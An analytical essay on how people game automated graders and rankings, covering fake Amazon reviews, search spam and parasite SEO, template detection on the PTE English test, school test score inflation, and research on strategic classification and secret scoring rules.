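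These numbers are invented, but He and colleagues found that ratings dropped and the share of one-star reviews rose once sellers stopped recruiting. This suggests many of the products were worse than their ratings had indicated. It also means customers unintentionally corrected the score faster than Amazon did. A search engine lacks this correction because a disappointed searcher can't post a bad review next to the link.

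A month can be long enough for a fake review to pay for itself. He and colleagues calculate how many extra sales that takes, allowing for the refund, tax and Amazon's commission. A $25 product that costs $15 to make needs 2.4 extra sales, while one that costs $20 to make needs 8.1, so buying reviews makes most sense for cheaply made goods with a high mark-up. Deleting the review three months later doesn't recover the money from those sales.

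Star ratings were also a poor warning of bought reviews. When the researchers first saw sellers recruiting reviewers, those sellers' products averaged 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for competing products, although earlier unrecorded campaigns may have contributed to the difference.

The recruiting campaigns lasted 23 days on average, but half ended within six days. If sellers had stopped at a constant rate, half would have ended within 16 days. The average is misleading here too, because many sellers recruited briefly, perhaps for a single day, while a few went on for more than a month.

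He and colleagues stress that these results, which come from an early draft, are descriptive. Sellers may have cut prices or advertised more when they started buying reviews, which would make the reviews look more effective than they were. The 100-day delay covers only reviews that Amazon deleted, some of which may have been genuine. Fake reviews that Amazon never caught lasted longer, and according to the workers who posted them, most fake app reviews on Google Play did too.

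### Spam that comes back between updates

Half-lives don't fit search spam very well, because spam that disappears can return. Google changes its ranking system in large, dated updates, and operators adapt to each one. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) tracked this for about a year. They wrote 7,392 queries asking for the best product of a given type, from headphones to anvils, and collected the top 20 results from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo once in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. Google made eleven substantial updates in that time, or about one every five weeks.

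The researchers measured spam partly by counting affiliate links, which earn a website a commission when a reader clicks through and buys something. Honest reviewers use these links too, but every page the researchers inspected with more than 100 of them belonged to a spam site. The researchers also sorted the most common websites by hand into categories such as web shops, magazines, genuine reviewers and spam.

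The number of affiliate links on Google's most link-heavy pages fell sharply after the updates of September 2022, and again after those of February and April 2023, but rose gradually between updates. Pure spam sites usually vanished quickly, especially after an update. Sites that mass-produced shallow reviews lasted longer, and some that disappeared after an update returned a few weeks later. Bevendorff and colleagues call the effect of Google's updates noticeable but "mostly short-lived".

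Affiliate spam still declined slightly overall. Google's results contained somewhat less of it at the end of the study than at the beginning. Bing started from a much worse position, but the number of links on the most link-heavy pages in its results fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023. The technique therefore survived the year but probably became less profitable. Someone who looked only at the weeks before or after an update would have misjudged both its survival and its profitability.

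Some of the sites may have disappeared without being caught, because ordinary pages also drop out of search results all the time. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) found that only 35.7% of the pages that Google returned for a query in October 2023 still appeared for the same query in March 2024. At a constant rate, that is a half-life of a little over three months for search results in general, so a spam page that vanishes after three months may not have been caught. The rapid disappearances just after updates are stronger evidence that sites were caught, though spam sites can also close for other reasons, and fortnightly snapshots can't show exactly when a site vanished.

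*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* also found that five Google updates during its study period barely changed the average quality of the websites in search results. This needn't contradict Bevendorff and colleagues, because searches for the best product of some type attract far more spam than most, and a large change in a few kinds of query can have little effect on an average over many.

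The data from Bevendorff and colleagues are much better evidence of how long the technique kept working than of whether the rankings stayed informative. Across the product searches, higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links on average and more repetitive text, the opposite of what a reader would hope for. The relationship between rank and affiliate links weakened on Google in the last weeks of the study. But the researchers didn't ask anyone whether the pages were useful, and a long, plainly written page with many links may be a good review.

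### Ranking spam on publishers' sites

A newspaper's site tends to rank well in search results because of its journalism, so a company that publishes discount codes can pay to put its pages there and rank higher than it would on its own site. The industry calls this parasite SEO, and Google calls it site reputation abuse.

Google introduced a policy against the practice in March 2024 and began enforcing it in May through "manual actions", in which a human reviewer penalises part of a site. Some placements came down within days. About a week after enforcement started, the trade site Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google had lifted some penalties because the sites had deleted their coupon pages or hidden them from search engines.

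Other publishers argued that the content was partly their own because they supervised it. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) rejected that argument in November, ruling that no amount of involvement by the host site made a difference if the aim was to exploit its ranking. It also warned that moving penalised pages to another established site might move the problem there too. The counterfeiters did the same thing when they redirected traffic to a new shop, but here the replacement site needs a ranking of its own.

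Enforcement reached Europe in January 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To Europe* (2025). Hello Partner (2025), which covers affiliate marketing, described before-and-after screenshots in which coupon pages from Le Monde, Le Figaro and Le Nouvel Obs had ranked at the top of the results and then no longer appeared. The penalties spread to German publishers within days. European placements lasted about eight months longer than American ones under the same written policy, only because Google enforced it later in Europe.

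Some operators buy the whole site instead of renting space on it. *The SEO parasites buying, exploiting and ultimately killing online newsbrands* (Waugh, 2026), an investigation for the trade publication Press Gazette, reports that a British company, Clickout Media, bought news sites about sport, technology and video games and filled them with casino links and AI-written articles. Former employees believed that it had done this to hundreds of sites. Clickout Media took over one of them, Sportslens, in 2023 or 2024, and by March 2026 the site could not be found on Google even by name. It was therefore useful for at most about three years, and Google may have acted much sooner. Waugh writes that the company typically abandons a site once Google penalises it.

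A placement of this kind is expensive but can be very lucrative. Clickout Media reportedly paid at least £12 million for one gambling publication. A marketer whom Waugh links to the company said in 2023 that firms like it could earn up to 35% of what gamblers lost, and that they quickly spent the money on more sites. An operator with many sites can afford to lose several a year if each has earned back its price before Google acts against it.

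A company may keep using a site after Google penalizes it. In March 2026 Google apparently removed the company's Esports Insider from its results. In July, Press Gazette (2026) found 28 new casino articles on the site's German version, under the name of a journalist the company had dismissed. It isn't clear whether these articles ranked well, so they show only that somebody still thought the technique worth trying.

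Google's repair lasted about 19 months in Europe. Publishers complained that manual actions were destroying a legitimate source of income, and in November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms. Breaking that law can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*. Google gave way on 28 August 2026, and under its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), manual actions of this type stopped affecting searches made in the European Economic Area two days later.

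The exploit may not have regained its full effect in Europe. Google said it might instead separate the offending section from the rest of the site, so that over time the section would rank on its own merits. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, points out that a coupon page could end up in much the same position either way, because a page that ranked highly only on a newspaper's reputation will fall without it. Separation takes longer than a penalty, which ends the effect at once, but Google hasn't disclosed how much longer.

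The new rule depends on the searcher's location rather than the publisher's, so the same coupon page can now be penalised for someone in Chicago and not for someone in Lyon. Researchers could use this to compare how long a placement keeps its effect with and without a penalty, which none of the earlier studies could do. But they would need to be careful about how they collected the rankings. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade-press reports that since September 2026 Google has been sending altered results to software that it suspects of tracking rankings, often with forums and social media in place of the tracked sites. One tracking company found this in 8% of its pages, and another put the share at 5% to 20%, depending on the provider. In data like these, a spam page can seem to have dropped out of the results when ordinary searchers still see it.

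## How graders are repaired and how the sellers respond

A repair is any change that a grader's owner makes to stop an exploit. It works until operators find a way around it, and where an exploit market exists, most operators can leave that work to a coach or a software firm. The Pearson Test of English (PTE), which many people take to qualify for a university place or an Australian visa, is the most useful case because Pearson's researchers have described both their repairs and how coaches responded.

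From the test's launch in 2009, its software gave no marks to answers that were off topic, the wrong length or not in English, which caught crude templates. *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024) reports that newer templates were harder to catch because they could seem relevant to almost any question. In 2022, after more than five years of research, Pearson added software that searched for memorised text in the essay task and two speaking tasks and gave zero to answers that contained enough of it.

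### Matching essays against known templates

Samant and colleagues explain that the essay detector uses a list of templates, so Pearson can add a new one as soon as somebody finds it, without retraining the program. An ordinary text classifier would probably learn the particular templates in its training essays and miss new ones.

The software cuts each template on the list into shorter pieces, since candidates often combine parts of several. It then moves along the essay a few words at a time, comparing each run of words with those pieces and with the question. A candidate who misremembers a word can still produce a match, because the software compares texts by Levenshtein distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions it takes to turn one text into another.

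Next the detector counts the words that match no template, the words that match nothing in the question, and the words that match neither, and expresses each count as a percentage of the essay. For example, filling each of the four gaps in the 225-word online template with three words from the question produces a 237-word essay. Only 12 of its words match no template, and all 12 match the question, so the third count is zero. Someone who recites a 60-word opening and then writes 180 fresh words about the topic has contributed 75% of the essay.

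A random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees, turns these six numbers into a score between 0 and 1. Experts labelled the essays used to train it as having little or no templating, some, or a significant amount. Only the last group counts as templated, and in the published experiment the detector flagged only essays that scored above 0.8.

The experiment used 319 essays, 213 for training and 106 for testing. Experts had put 55 of the test essays in the top group. The detector flagged 32 essays, all from that group, so its precision (the share of flagged essays that really were templated) was 100%. Its recall (the share of templated essays it caught) was 58%.

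The perfect precision comes from a small sample. The detector flagged none of the other 51 essays, but a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of such essays would also flag none of the 51 about one time in fourteen. Some of the 23 essays it missed had less templated text than the ones it flagged with high confidence. Others used templates that weren't on the list, which became the bigger problem once the detector was in use.

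### Why the detections faded

After Pearson released the first version, the share of essays it flagged declined steadily. Influencers and forums were telling candidates that the "algorithm had changed". A decline like this is ambiguous, because, leaving false alarms aside:

share flagged = share using templates × share of those the detector catches

If 20% of candidates use templates and the detector catches 58% of them, it flags 11.6% of essays. A fall to 5.8% could mean that half the users had stopped using templates, or that half had switched to ones the detector didn't know. Samant and colleagues suspected a switch, and recent essays and social media confirmed that new templates were circulating. Some candidates may also have stopped using templates, but the paper has no figures for that.

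Pearson updated its list and started comparing large numbers of candidates' answers, which can reveal a shared passage that nobody has found online. Detections jumped after each new release, then declined again as coaches changed their templates, much as affiliate spam returned between Google's updates. The published graph covers several months and more than one release, so the coaches evidently needed only weeks or months to adapt. The graph omits the dates and percentages, so nobody outside Pearson can calculate how long a release's effect on detections takes to fall by half.

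### Adding human markers

Pearson had set the detector to act alone only in clear cases, because human raters agree only about 80% of the time on whether an answer is gamed. Borderline answers kept their scores. According to *LATEST UPDATE*, a notice to candidates from the agency Western Overseas, people began checking every answer to two speaking tasks, describing an image and retelling a lecture, on 4 November 2024. Before then, TOEFL Resources noted, human raters had seen only answers that the software flagged as anomalous.

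These raters mark only the content of an answer, and they see a short verdict from the detector, such as "Some evidence of gaming". A senior rater settles any disagreement between the rater and the software. The verdict should help, because one rater sees only a few of the templates in circulation, while the software searches for all the known ones. But it could also make raters too ready to agree with the software. Hughes and Clesham's trial can't rule this out, since its raters didn't see the verdicts. Among its 998 candidates, speaking scores with and without human marking correlated at 0.95. However, people in a trial presumably had less reason to recite a template than people who needed a visa.

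Pearson went further on 7 August 2025, the date given in VisaEnvoy's *PTE Academic Test Enhancements*. It added two speaking tasks and extended human marking to the content of seven of the 22 task types, including the essay, according to Pearson's *PTE changes 2025*. By the average weights in Pearson's *Scoring Information for Teachers and Partners*, those seven types make up about 54% of the overall score. Software still marks pronunciation and fluency, but an answer that gets zero for content gets no other points either. Much of the test is therefore no longer graded entirely by software, because a person now judges the content of each answer.

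Human marking may also help with templates that never appear in public. TOEFL Resources' *more on templates and human raters* points out that some students pay well-known coaches high fees for personalised templates that nobody else will use. Searching the web or comparing candidates' answers would not reveal these templates. A human rater might not recognise one either, but could still mark the answer down for failing to address the question. These templates are unlikely to spread far because the coach has to write a new one for each customer.

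Samant and colleagues see a hopeful sign in how coaches' advice has changed since Pearson released the first detectors. Online videos increasingly tell candidates that a template alone won't earn a high score, and that they must write about the question, fill the template's gaps with more than single words and avoid mistakes in what they add. Someone who can do that already has much of the ability the test is meant to measure, so the advice is closer to honest preparation.

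Coaching firms have changed their advertising too. Vision Language Experts' *PTE Templates* says templates work "not as reliably as before" since the August 2025 changes, and E2Language's *PTE in 2026* offers "flexible frameworks, not rigid scripts". Alfa PTE still publishes templates and says they work, but warns that memorised answers that ignore the question will score poorly.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any change to a test gives coaches a reason to sell a new course, and a flexible framework may just be a template with bigger blanks. A better check would be to see whether coached candidates do as well on another English test they haven't prepared for. Researchers have made that kind of comparison in American schools, where the cycle of repair and response is much slower.

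### A school district changes its test

Replacing a test can work like a repair even if nobody meant it to stop an exploit, because much of what teachers have learned about the old test stops being useful. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, followed third-graders in a large, poor urban district that replaced one commercial multiple-choice test with another after 1986. The district published each school's results in grade equivalents, which express scores in school years and months. The national average for third-graders tested in spring was 3.7, or the seventh month of third grade.

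In 1986 the median school scored 4.25 in mathematics on the old test. A year later it scored 3.7 on the new test. By 1990 it was back at about 4.3, and much of the recovery had come between the first and second years. The researchers then gave the old test again to 840 pupils in 36 schools, and the median school scored 3.83. On the test that schools no longer prepared for, pupils were about four months behind the district's pupils of 1986.

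Part of the initial drop occurred because the new test's publisher had set its national average seven years later than the old test's, when the standard was higher. Once the researchers adjusted for this, the median school in 1990 was about six months further ahead on the new test than on the old one. About 750 pupils took both tests that year, and their median mathematics scores differed by seven months, a gap that differences between the schools or pupils sampled can't explain.

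Reading scores followed a different pattern. The median school fell from 3.8 to 3.0 when the test changed and had reached only 3.1 by 1990. When the old test was given again, the median school scored 3.4, which after the adjustment was almost the same as its score on the new test. The lower score may therefore have been more accurate, because schools had lost their advantage on the old test and hadn't gained one on the new test. Pupils may also have become worse readers. Either way, teachers don't automatically learn to raise scores on a new test.

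Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon [updated]*, objects that the study is a conference paper that never went through peer review, and that nobody can repeat it because it keeps the district and both tests anonymous. He also objects that it describes the testing programme as "perceived as high-stakes" without explaining what the stakes were. He argues that the mathematics curriculum could have changed in four years, that two independently written tests needn't give the same result, and that pupils try harder on a test that counts. He blames inflated scores on lax security and cheating by educators.

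The objection about effort is the easiest to answer. Koretz and colleagues gave 136 pupils another version of the new test a few weeks after the real one, with nothing at stake, and the median mathematics scores were 4.8 and 4.9. Since removing the stakes made so little difference, a lack of effort is unlikely to explain the seven-month gap on the old test. Phelps finds the similar scores suspicious, arguing that real stakes should have made pupils try harder. But the pressure may have fallen on the teachers, whose schools' results were made public, rather than on the eight-year-olds.

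The same check is evidence against simple cheating. If teachers had drilled the exact questions, scores would have fallen on a version with different ones, unless the extra practice happened to offset the drop. Phelps's own analysis also gives little support to the security explanation. In a regression on 20 states with data from the late 1980s, he found no detectable effect of test security on score inflation, though he concedes that the data were too poor for a good test.

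His point about the curriculum is stronger. Pupils might have done better on the new test because their lessons now covered its topics, and worse on the old one because the lessons had dropped some of its topics. That would be reallocation, which isn't necessarily an exploit, and nobody can check how much the tests' contents differed without knowing their names. To limit this problem, the researchers also wrote a test that matched the new one in content but used different kinds of questions, such as open-ended ones. Even after the researchers used two other districts to adjust for its difficulty, pupils scored seven months lower on it in mathematics. The study is therefore good evidence that much of the recovery was specific to the test, but it can't show how much came from exploits and how much from a narrower curriculum.

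One anonymous district is weak evidence for a general rule, but other places have shown a similar rise. Hoff (2000), in *Testing's Ups and Downs Predictable*, writes that scores on a new state test usually start low, climb quickly for a couple of years, level off and eventually slip. In Washington state, the share of fourth-graders who met the mathematics standard rose from 21.4% in 1997 to 37.3% two years later. Maryland's pass rate rose from 31.7% to 44.1% between 1993 and 1998, then dipped. Massachusetts, however, had no significant gain in its second year. Some of these gains were probably real learning, though we can't tell from the scores alone. Robert Linn, one of Koretz's co-authors, told Hoff that policymakers often lose patience when scores fall and look for a new test, which starts the cycle again.

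The difference in speed between the PTE and the schools comes from how quickly and how often results arrive. PTE candidates usually get their results within two days, and coaches can pool those results all year. The district tested its pupils once a year, so a teacher who tried something new had to wait until the next spring to see whether it had worked.

### How often to repair

An owner who can't stop sellers from adapting can still repair the grader more often. Suppose that nobody has a working exploit for the first 30 days after a repair. Use then rises in a straight line for 60 days until 20% of candidates have a new version, and stays there until the next repair. With T for the number of days between repairs, the average percentage of scores affected is:

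(T − 30)² / 6T, if T is between 30 and 90

20 − 1,200 / T, if T is 90 or more

In a 180-day repair cycle, nobody uses the exploit for the first 30 days, use averages 10% over the next 60, and it stays at 20% for the last 90. If candidates arrive at a steady rate, the exploit is used for 13.3% of scores over the whole cycle. If the owner repairs the grader every 60 days instead, use reaches only 10% before the next repair and averages 2.5% over the cycle.

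| Days between repairs | Average share of scores affected |
|---|---|
| 365 | 16.7% |
| 180 | 13.3% |
| 90 | 6.7% |
| 60 | 2.5% |

Tripling the number of repairs therefore reduces the damage by more than four-fifths. Going from one repair a year to two reduces it much less, because the exploit still finishes spreading less than halfway through each cycle.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how fast the sellers are. If they need only 10 days to find a new version and candidates take only 20 days to adopt it, repairing every 60 days leaves 13.3% of scores affected, the same as before. Sellers might even learn to work faster if repairs are frequent, since each repair gives them a new lesson to sell to the same customers. Frequent repairs could also put buyers off, because someone who books an exam two months ahead has less reason to pay for a template that may stop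 working before then.

The model also assumes that each repair stops every user, which Pearson's detector didn't do. If a repair stops only 58% of them, the detector's recall in the experiment, and the other 42% carry on, the average is 16.1% with repairs every 180 days and 9.9% with repairs every 60 days. Even continuous repairs couldn't bring it below 8.4%. The money may then be better spent on catching more of the templates than on updating the detector more often.

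Adding templates to a list is a quick repair. Designing new tasks takes much longer. Hughes and Clesham expect candidates to learn to game those too, but still want tasks that better resist memorised answers. The most drastic option is to change the whole format, as ETS did when it returned the GRE to paper in parts of East Asia.

### What repairs cost

Any detector strict enough to be useful may punish some honest candidates. Before letting the essay detector change scores, Pearson ran it on 2,000 randomly chosen essays and had two people independently judge the same essays. The two people agreed on 1,530. In 16 of those, or about 1%, the detector flagged gaming and neither person did. Researchers reread the 16, found large amounts of known template text in every one, and concluded that the detector had been right.

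They may well have been correct, since people overlook templates they haven't seen before. But whoever reread the essays evidently knew that the software had flagged them, so this is less convincing than a blind check. The count also leaves out the 470 essays the two people disagreed on, which are the hardest to decide fairly.

When a repair deters most cheating, even a low rate of false alarms becomes a bigger problem because a larger share of the people flagged are innocent. Suppose a detector catches 58% of template users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If 20% of candidates use templates, about 6% of those flagged are innocent. If the repair reduces template use to 2% of candidates, that share rises to about 46%, even though the detector is as accurate as before.

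A mistaken zero can do serious harm, because the essay accounts for about 31% of the PTE's writing score and a visa may depend on that score. Since August 2025 a human marker should catch some of the mistakes. Candidates can also ask for human raters to rescore the test without the software, but Pearson allows only one rescore per test and the result can be lower. Pearson doesn't explain why a score changed, so someone who got a zero for suspected memorisation may never find out that this was the reason. Some candidates who did recite a template acted in good faith, on the advice of a coach they had paid. This is partly why Hughes and Clesham write of "gaming" instead of cheating.

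Repairs also make old and new scores harder to compare. Universities and governments treat a PTE score as equivalent to a particular score on IELTS, a rival English test, and a change to the PTE can make that equivalence inaccurate. Hughes and Clesham (2025), in *Establishing score concordance between the enhanced PTE Academic and IELTS Academic*, had 1,522 people take both tests within 90 days of each other, mainly because Pearson was about to change the PTE. They collected the results in four countries from September to November 2024. An owner who repaired a test every 60 days couldn't run a study like this each time, so frequent repairs are practical only if they don't change honest candidates' scores.

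Australia changed its visa requirements on the same day the new PTE began. The highest category had required 79 in each skill. According to Pearson's *New DHA visa requirements for PTE Academic*, that category now requires 88 in speaking, 85 in writing, 70 in reading and 69 in listening. A candidate who scored 80 in every skill would have qualified with a test taken on 6 August but not with one taken on 8 August. People who took the test before the change can still use the old requirements, even if they apply later.

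The rise from 79 to 88 does not measure how much templates had inflated speaking scores. Pearson's earlier studies had published equivalents only for the overall score, which is presumably why the old requirement was the same for every skill. Hughes and Clesham attribute the differences between skills to the distribution of IELTS scores, with very few candidates getting the top score in speaking or writing. They also say that the relationship between the two tests' overall scores has remained stable. IDP's *New English language testing data* instead finds "significant differences" from the tables that institutions were using. IDP part-owns IELTS and so has its own interest in the result. Still, both statements can be true, because the overall scores can keep their old relationship while the equivalents for separate skills change.

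The new requirements left it unclear what PTE score applicants needed under some employers' contracts. Peak Migration's *New English language tests approved for student and skilled visas* notes that some Australian labour agreements ask for an overall IELTS score of 5.0 "or equivalent". The government had set new PTE scores for each skill but no overall score.

Pearson hasn't published what its repairs cost. It now pays people to mark answers that software used to mark alone, but said in 2025 that the price of the test would stay the same, so it seems to have absorbed the expense, at least at first. Marking errors can be expensive too. Times Higher Education's *IELTS fined £875,000 over marking failures* (2026) reports that a problem with an automated system led to wrong marks on nearly 100,000 IELTS tests. The fine, from the regulator Ofqual, comes to about £9 per affected test. The problem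 had nothing to do with templates, but an owner who changes the marking software every two months has more chances to introduce a similar fault.

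## Whether keeping the scoring rule secret helps

Coaches can't adapt to a repair until they work out what changed, so an owner may hope to slow them down by revealing as little as possible. The owner is assuming that people need to know a scoring rule to exploit it, and that secrecy keeps them from learning it. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) describes secrecy, usually combined with regular retraining, as one of two common defences against manipulation. The other is to score only features that seem hard to fake.

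Exploits depend on knowledge, but people who use a template or a humaniser don't need that knowledge themselves. So secrecy has to work against the people who find and sell exploits, who have the most reason to spend time and money learning the rule.

People can learn a lot about a secret scoring rule from the scores it produces. Björkegren and colleagues quote a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who studied a lender's approvals for several months, using 30 SIM cards to generate different phone records. Once he had worked out the rule, he took $30,000 in one day and vanished.

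People can work out a simple rule much faster. Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores above a secret cutoff between 0 and 100. Someone who can control their score and apply repeatedly tries 50 first, then 25 if approved or 75 if rejected, and keeps halving the remaining range. Seven applications are enough to locate the cutoff to within a point, because seven halvings divide the range by 128. A rule that combines many features takes far more attempts to work out, but a coach can spread them over hundreds of pupils. Owners can limit attempts, charge for them or report results less precisely, though this also makes the grader less useful to honest people.

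So secrecy mostly delays the spread of an exploit, perhaps not by much, because in the Bass equation rarer discoveries do little to slow the spread once people start copying each other.

### When everyone knows the rule

Before judging what secrecy adds, it helps to know how well a grader can do without it. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016) set out the standard model in *Strategic Classification*. The grader publishes a rule, people pay to change their features if the result is worth the cost, and the grader chooses the rule with those changes in mind. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Independent Manipulation*, write a person's decision as a choice of new features, x′, that maximises:

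f(x′) − λc(x, x′)

Here x is the person's original features, and f(x′) is 1 if the grader accepts the person and 0 if it doesn't. The cost of the change is c, and λ is the weight of that cost relative to the benefit of acceptance. People therefore change their features only if the benefit of acceptance outweighs the lowest cost of getting accepted.

Suppose a lender knows only one thing about each applicant, a score from 0 to 100 based on how they use their bank account. If nobody manipulates the score, it predicts repayment perfectly, since everyone at 60 or above would repay a loan and nobody below 60 would. The lender has 1,000 applicants, spread evenly over the scale. A loan is worth $1,000 to each applicant, and each artificial point costs $50, so any of them would pay for up to 20 points to get a loan.

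If the lender publishes a cutoff of 60, everyone who starts at 40 or above can reach it, and the lender makes 200 bad loans. If it publishes a cutoff of 80 instead, only applicants who start at 60 or above can reach it. The lender then approves exactly the right people, even though everyone knows the rule and many manipulate their scores.

The good applicants pay for this accuracy. The 200 who start between 60 and 80 spend an average of $500 each, or $100,000 in total, to prove what their original scores already showed.

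The solution also relies on everyone facing the same costs. If half of the applicants could buy points for $25, a cutoff of 80 would let in 100 people who couldn't repay. The problem gets much harder with many features and unequal costs. Hardt and colleagues proved that finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case, but they found one for certain kinds of cost.

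### When people have to guess

If the lender could keep its rule completely secret, nobody would have any reason to spend anything on changing their score, and the lender would make no mistakes with a cutoff of 60. No published rule can match that, but applicants usually know something about a secret rule.

Suppose applicants know that the cutoff is either 60 or 80 and think the two are equally likely. An applicant at 65 will get the loan anyway if the cutoff is 60, so raising the score to 80 has only a 50% chance of making a difference. That chance is worth $500 and the extra points cost $750, so the applicant does nothing. By the same reasoning, applicants pay to reach 80 only if they start at 70 or above, and pay to reach 60 only if they start between 50 and 60.

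| Actual cutoff | Errors if the lender publishes it | Errors if applicants have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 200 bad applicants accepted | 100 bad applicants accepted |
| 80 | None | 100 good applicants rejected |

Secrecy halves the errors of the naive rule, but it undermines the rule that the lender designed to account for manipulation, which works only if good applicants know they should raise their scores.

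Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) studied this effect in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*. In their model, the grader uses a rule designed for people who know it, but people have to infer the rule from a limited sample of past decisions. They define the "price of opacity" as the error rate with the rule hidden minus the error rate with the rule published, so a positive price means secrecy makes the grader less accurate.

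They prove a condition under which the price must be positive, and a simplified version takes only a few lines. Suppose the published rule gets a share e of all decisions wrong, and hiding it changes a share E of the decisions. Each changed decision was either right before and wrong now, or the reverse. At most e of them were wrong before, so at least E − e are wrong now. Therefore:

price of opacity ≥ (E − e) − e = E − 2e

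Secrecy does harm whenever it changes more than twice as many decisions as the published rule gets wrong. With the cutoff at 80, secrecy changes 10% of decisions and the published rule makes no errors, so secrecy raises the error rate by at least 10 percentage points. With the cutoff at 60, secrecy also changes 10% of decisions, but the published rule gets 20% wrong. In that case the formula gives no useful lower limit on the harm, and secrecy helps.

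The result applies most strongly to owners who already have a good rule, and much less to a crude grader such as Edgenuity's, which made so many errors once its rule was public that secrecy could have prevented many of them.

Secrets also leak to some people before others. Suppose a share s of the applicants know the cutoff and the rest do nothing. A cutoff of 60 then produces 200s errors, all bad applicants who knew the rule. A cutoff of 80 produces 200(1 − s) errors, all good applicants who didn't. The lender should use 60 while fewer than half know and 80 after that. With the better cutoff, it makes no errors when nobody or everybody knows the rule. Errors peak at 100 when exactly half know, and no cutoff between 60 and 80 reduces that number. The lender also has to know s to pick the right cutoff, and owners seldom know how far an exploit has spread.

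### Learning from other applicants

People who can't see a scoring rule often look at their friends' results. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2022) models groups whose members see only each other's features and scores. Each group estimates the rule from this information, and its members then put their effort into what the estimate suggests will raise their scores. If nobody in a group has taken an advanced mathematics course, the group can't discover that the course counts.

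In this model, effort can change a person's real quality, so it matters whether people improve, not only whether they fool the grader. Bechavod and colleagues prove that a rule chosen to produce the most improvement overall can make some groups worse, because members of those groups act on the part of the rule they can see, which may not reward the changes that would help them. In many natural cases, however, a single rule can give every group the most improvement available to it.

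Lv and colleagues assume instead that people copy individuals. Applicants expect similar people to get similar decisions, so they try to come within a certain distance of someone the grader has visibly accepted. Lv and colleagues prove that the standard model can't represent this, because a person's choice depends on which accepted people are nearby as well as on the rule. The proof follows almost directly from their definition of copying, but copying is important for secrecy because an employer can hide how its software ranks CVs much more easily than whom it hired.

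Copying can also do less damage than full knowledge. In the loan example with a cutoff of 60, an applicant with a score of 45 who knows the rule will pay $750 to reach the cutoff. If that applicant knows only that a friend got a loan with a score of 72, they will give up, because matching the friend would cost $1,350. An applicant at 55 would still copy the friend, but would pay $850 when $250 would have been enough.

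Barsotti, Koçer and Santos (2022) found a similar benefit in *Transparency, Detection and Imitation in Strategic Classification*, which simulates a bank that explains its decisions and applicants who adapt to the explanations. Imitation among the applicants could limit the harm to the bank's accuracy even when the explanations were transparent. Good detection of faked information also made transparency less risky. These simulations show only that imitation can help under the chosen assumptions.

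*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models lenders and applicants who adapt to each other over time. A strategy spreads if it does better than average. Good applicants either apply as they are or work to improve further. Bad applicants either fake their information or really improve, which takes more effort. Moderate lenders can't spot fakes. Strict lenders can, but they also reject good applicants who haven't improved further.

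In the main example, half of the applicants are good, and a bad loan costs a lender five times what a good loan earns. Every starting point that Couto and colleagues tried led to the same result. Lenders became strict, and bad applicants kept faking without success. The lenders' decisions were accurate, but good applicants bore the cost of meeting the higher standard, as they did with the published cutoff of 80.

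Moderate lending can survive widespread faking only if the good loans cover the bad ones. With p for the share of good applicants, and a gain of 10 on a good loan against a loss of 50 on a bad one, this requires:

10p > 50(1 − p), so p > 5/6

The outcome changed when moderate lenders could spot fakes. From 96% of starting points, the system ended with moderate lenders, good applicants who paid nothing extra, and bad applicants who improved for real. Couto and colleagues also let strict lenders tell rejected applicants what to improve. This could also lead all the bad applicants to improve, although good applicants often still had to pay. From some starting points the system cycled instead: lenders relaxed, faking increased, lenders tightened again, and applicants went back to improving.

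This result favors openness, but it depends on the assumption that strict lenders still catch every fake after they have explained what they want, which defenders of secrecy would dispute. The model supports giving explanations where a lender can check the answers, for instance against an employer's payroll, but not where it has to take the applicant's word.

### An experiment in Nairobi

None of these models shows how real people respond to a hidden rule. The best evidence comes from an experiment that Björkegren and colleagues ran in Kenya in 2019 and early 2020 with 1,557 smartphone owners. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, including the number and timing of calls and texts. The app imitated the lending apps that many Kenyans use, which set credit limits from the same kind of data. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans,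 so the app paid weekly rewards instead.

The researchers first paid people to change one behaviour at a time, to measure how easily they could manipulate it. One payment was 12 shillings for each incoming call. The number of texts sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people called during working hours. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, which depend on somebody else.

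In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, or about $10, if it predicted that a participant was, for example, a high earner. Some participants saw only that offer, while others also saw the formula and a slider calculator showing what different behaviour would earn. One example formula, from the study's online appendix (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*), paid 200 shillings, minus 1 for every ten texts sent, minus another 1 for every ten evening texts sent or received, plus 5 for every ten calls made.

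When people had to guess the formula, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4% when they could see it. For example, when the app was meant to identify high earners, people who couldn't see the formula seemed to make fewer calls and send more texts, although the formula rewarded the opposite. Most of the individual estimates are too imprecise to rely on, but the overall contrast supports the idea that people need some knowledge of a rule to exploit it.

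The researchers tested two kinds of rule. The standard rule used whatever best predicted the characteristic before anyone had a reason to manipulate it. The robust rule also allowed for how easily people could change each behaviour. Suppose a rule pays β cents for each extra call or text, and a change of size d costs the participant cd²/2 in effort. The participant gains most by choosing:

d = β / c

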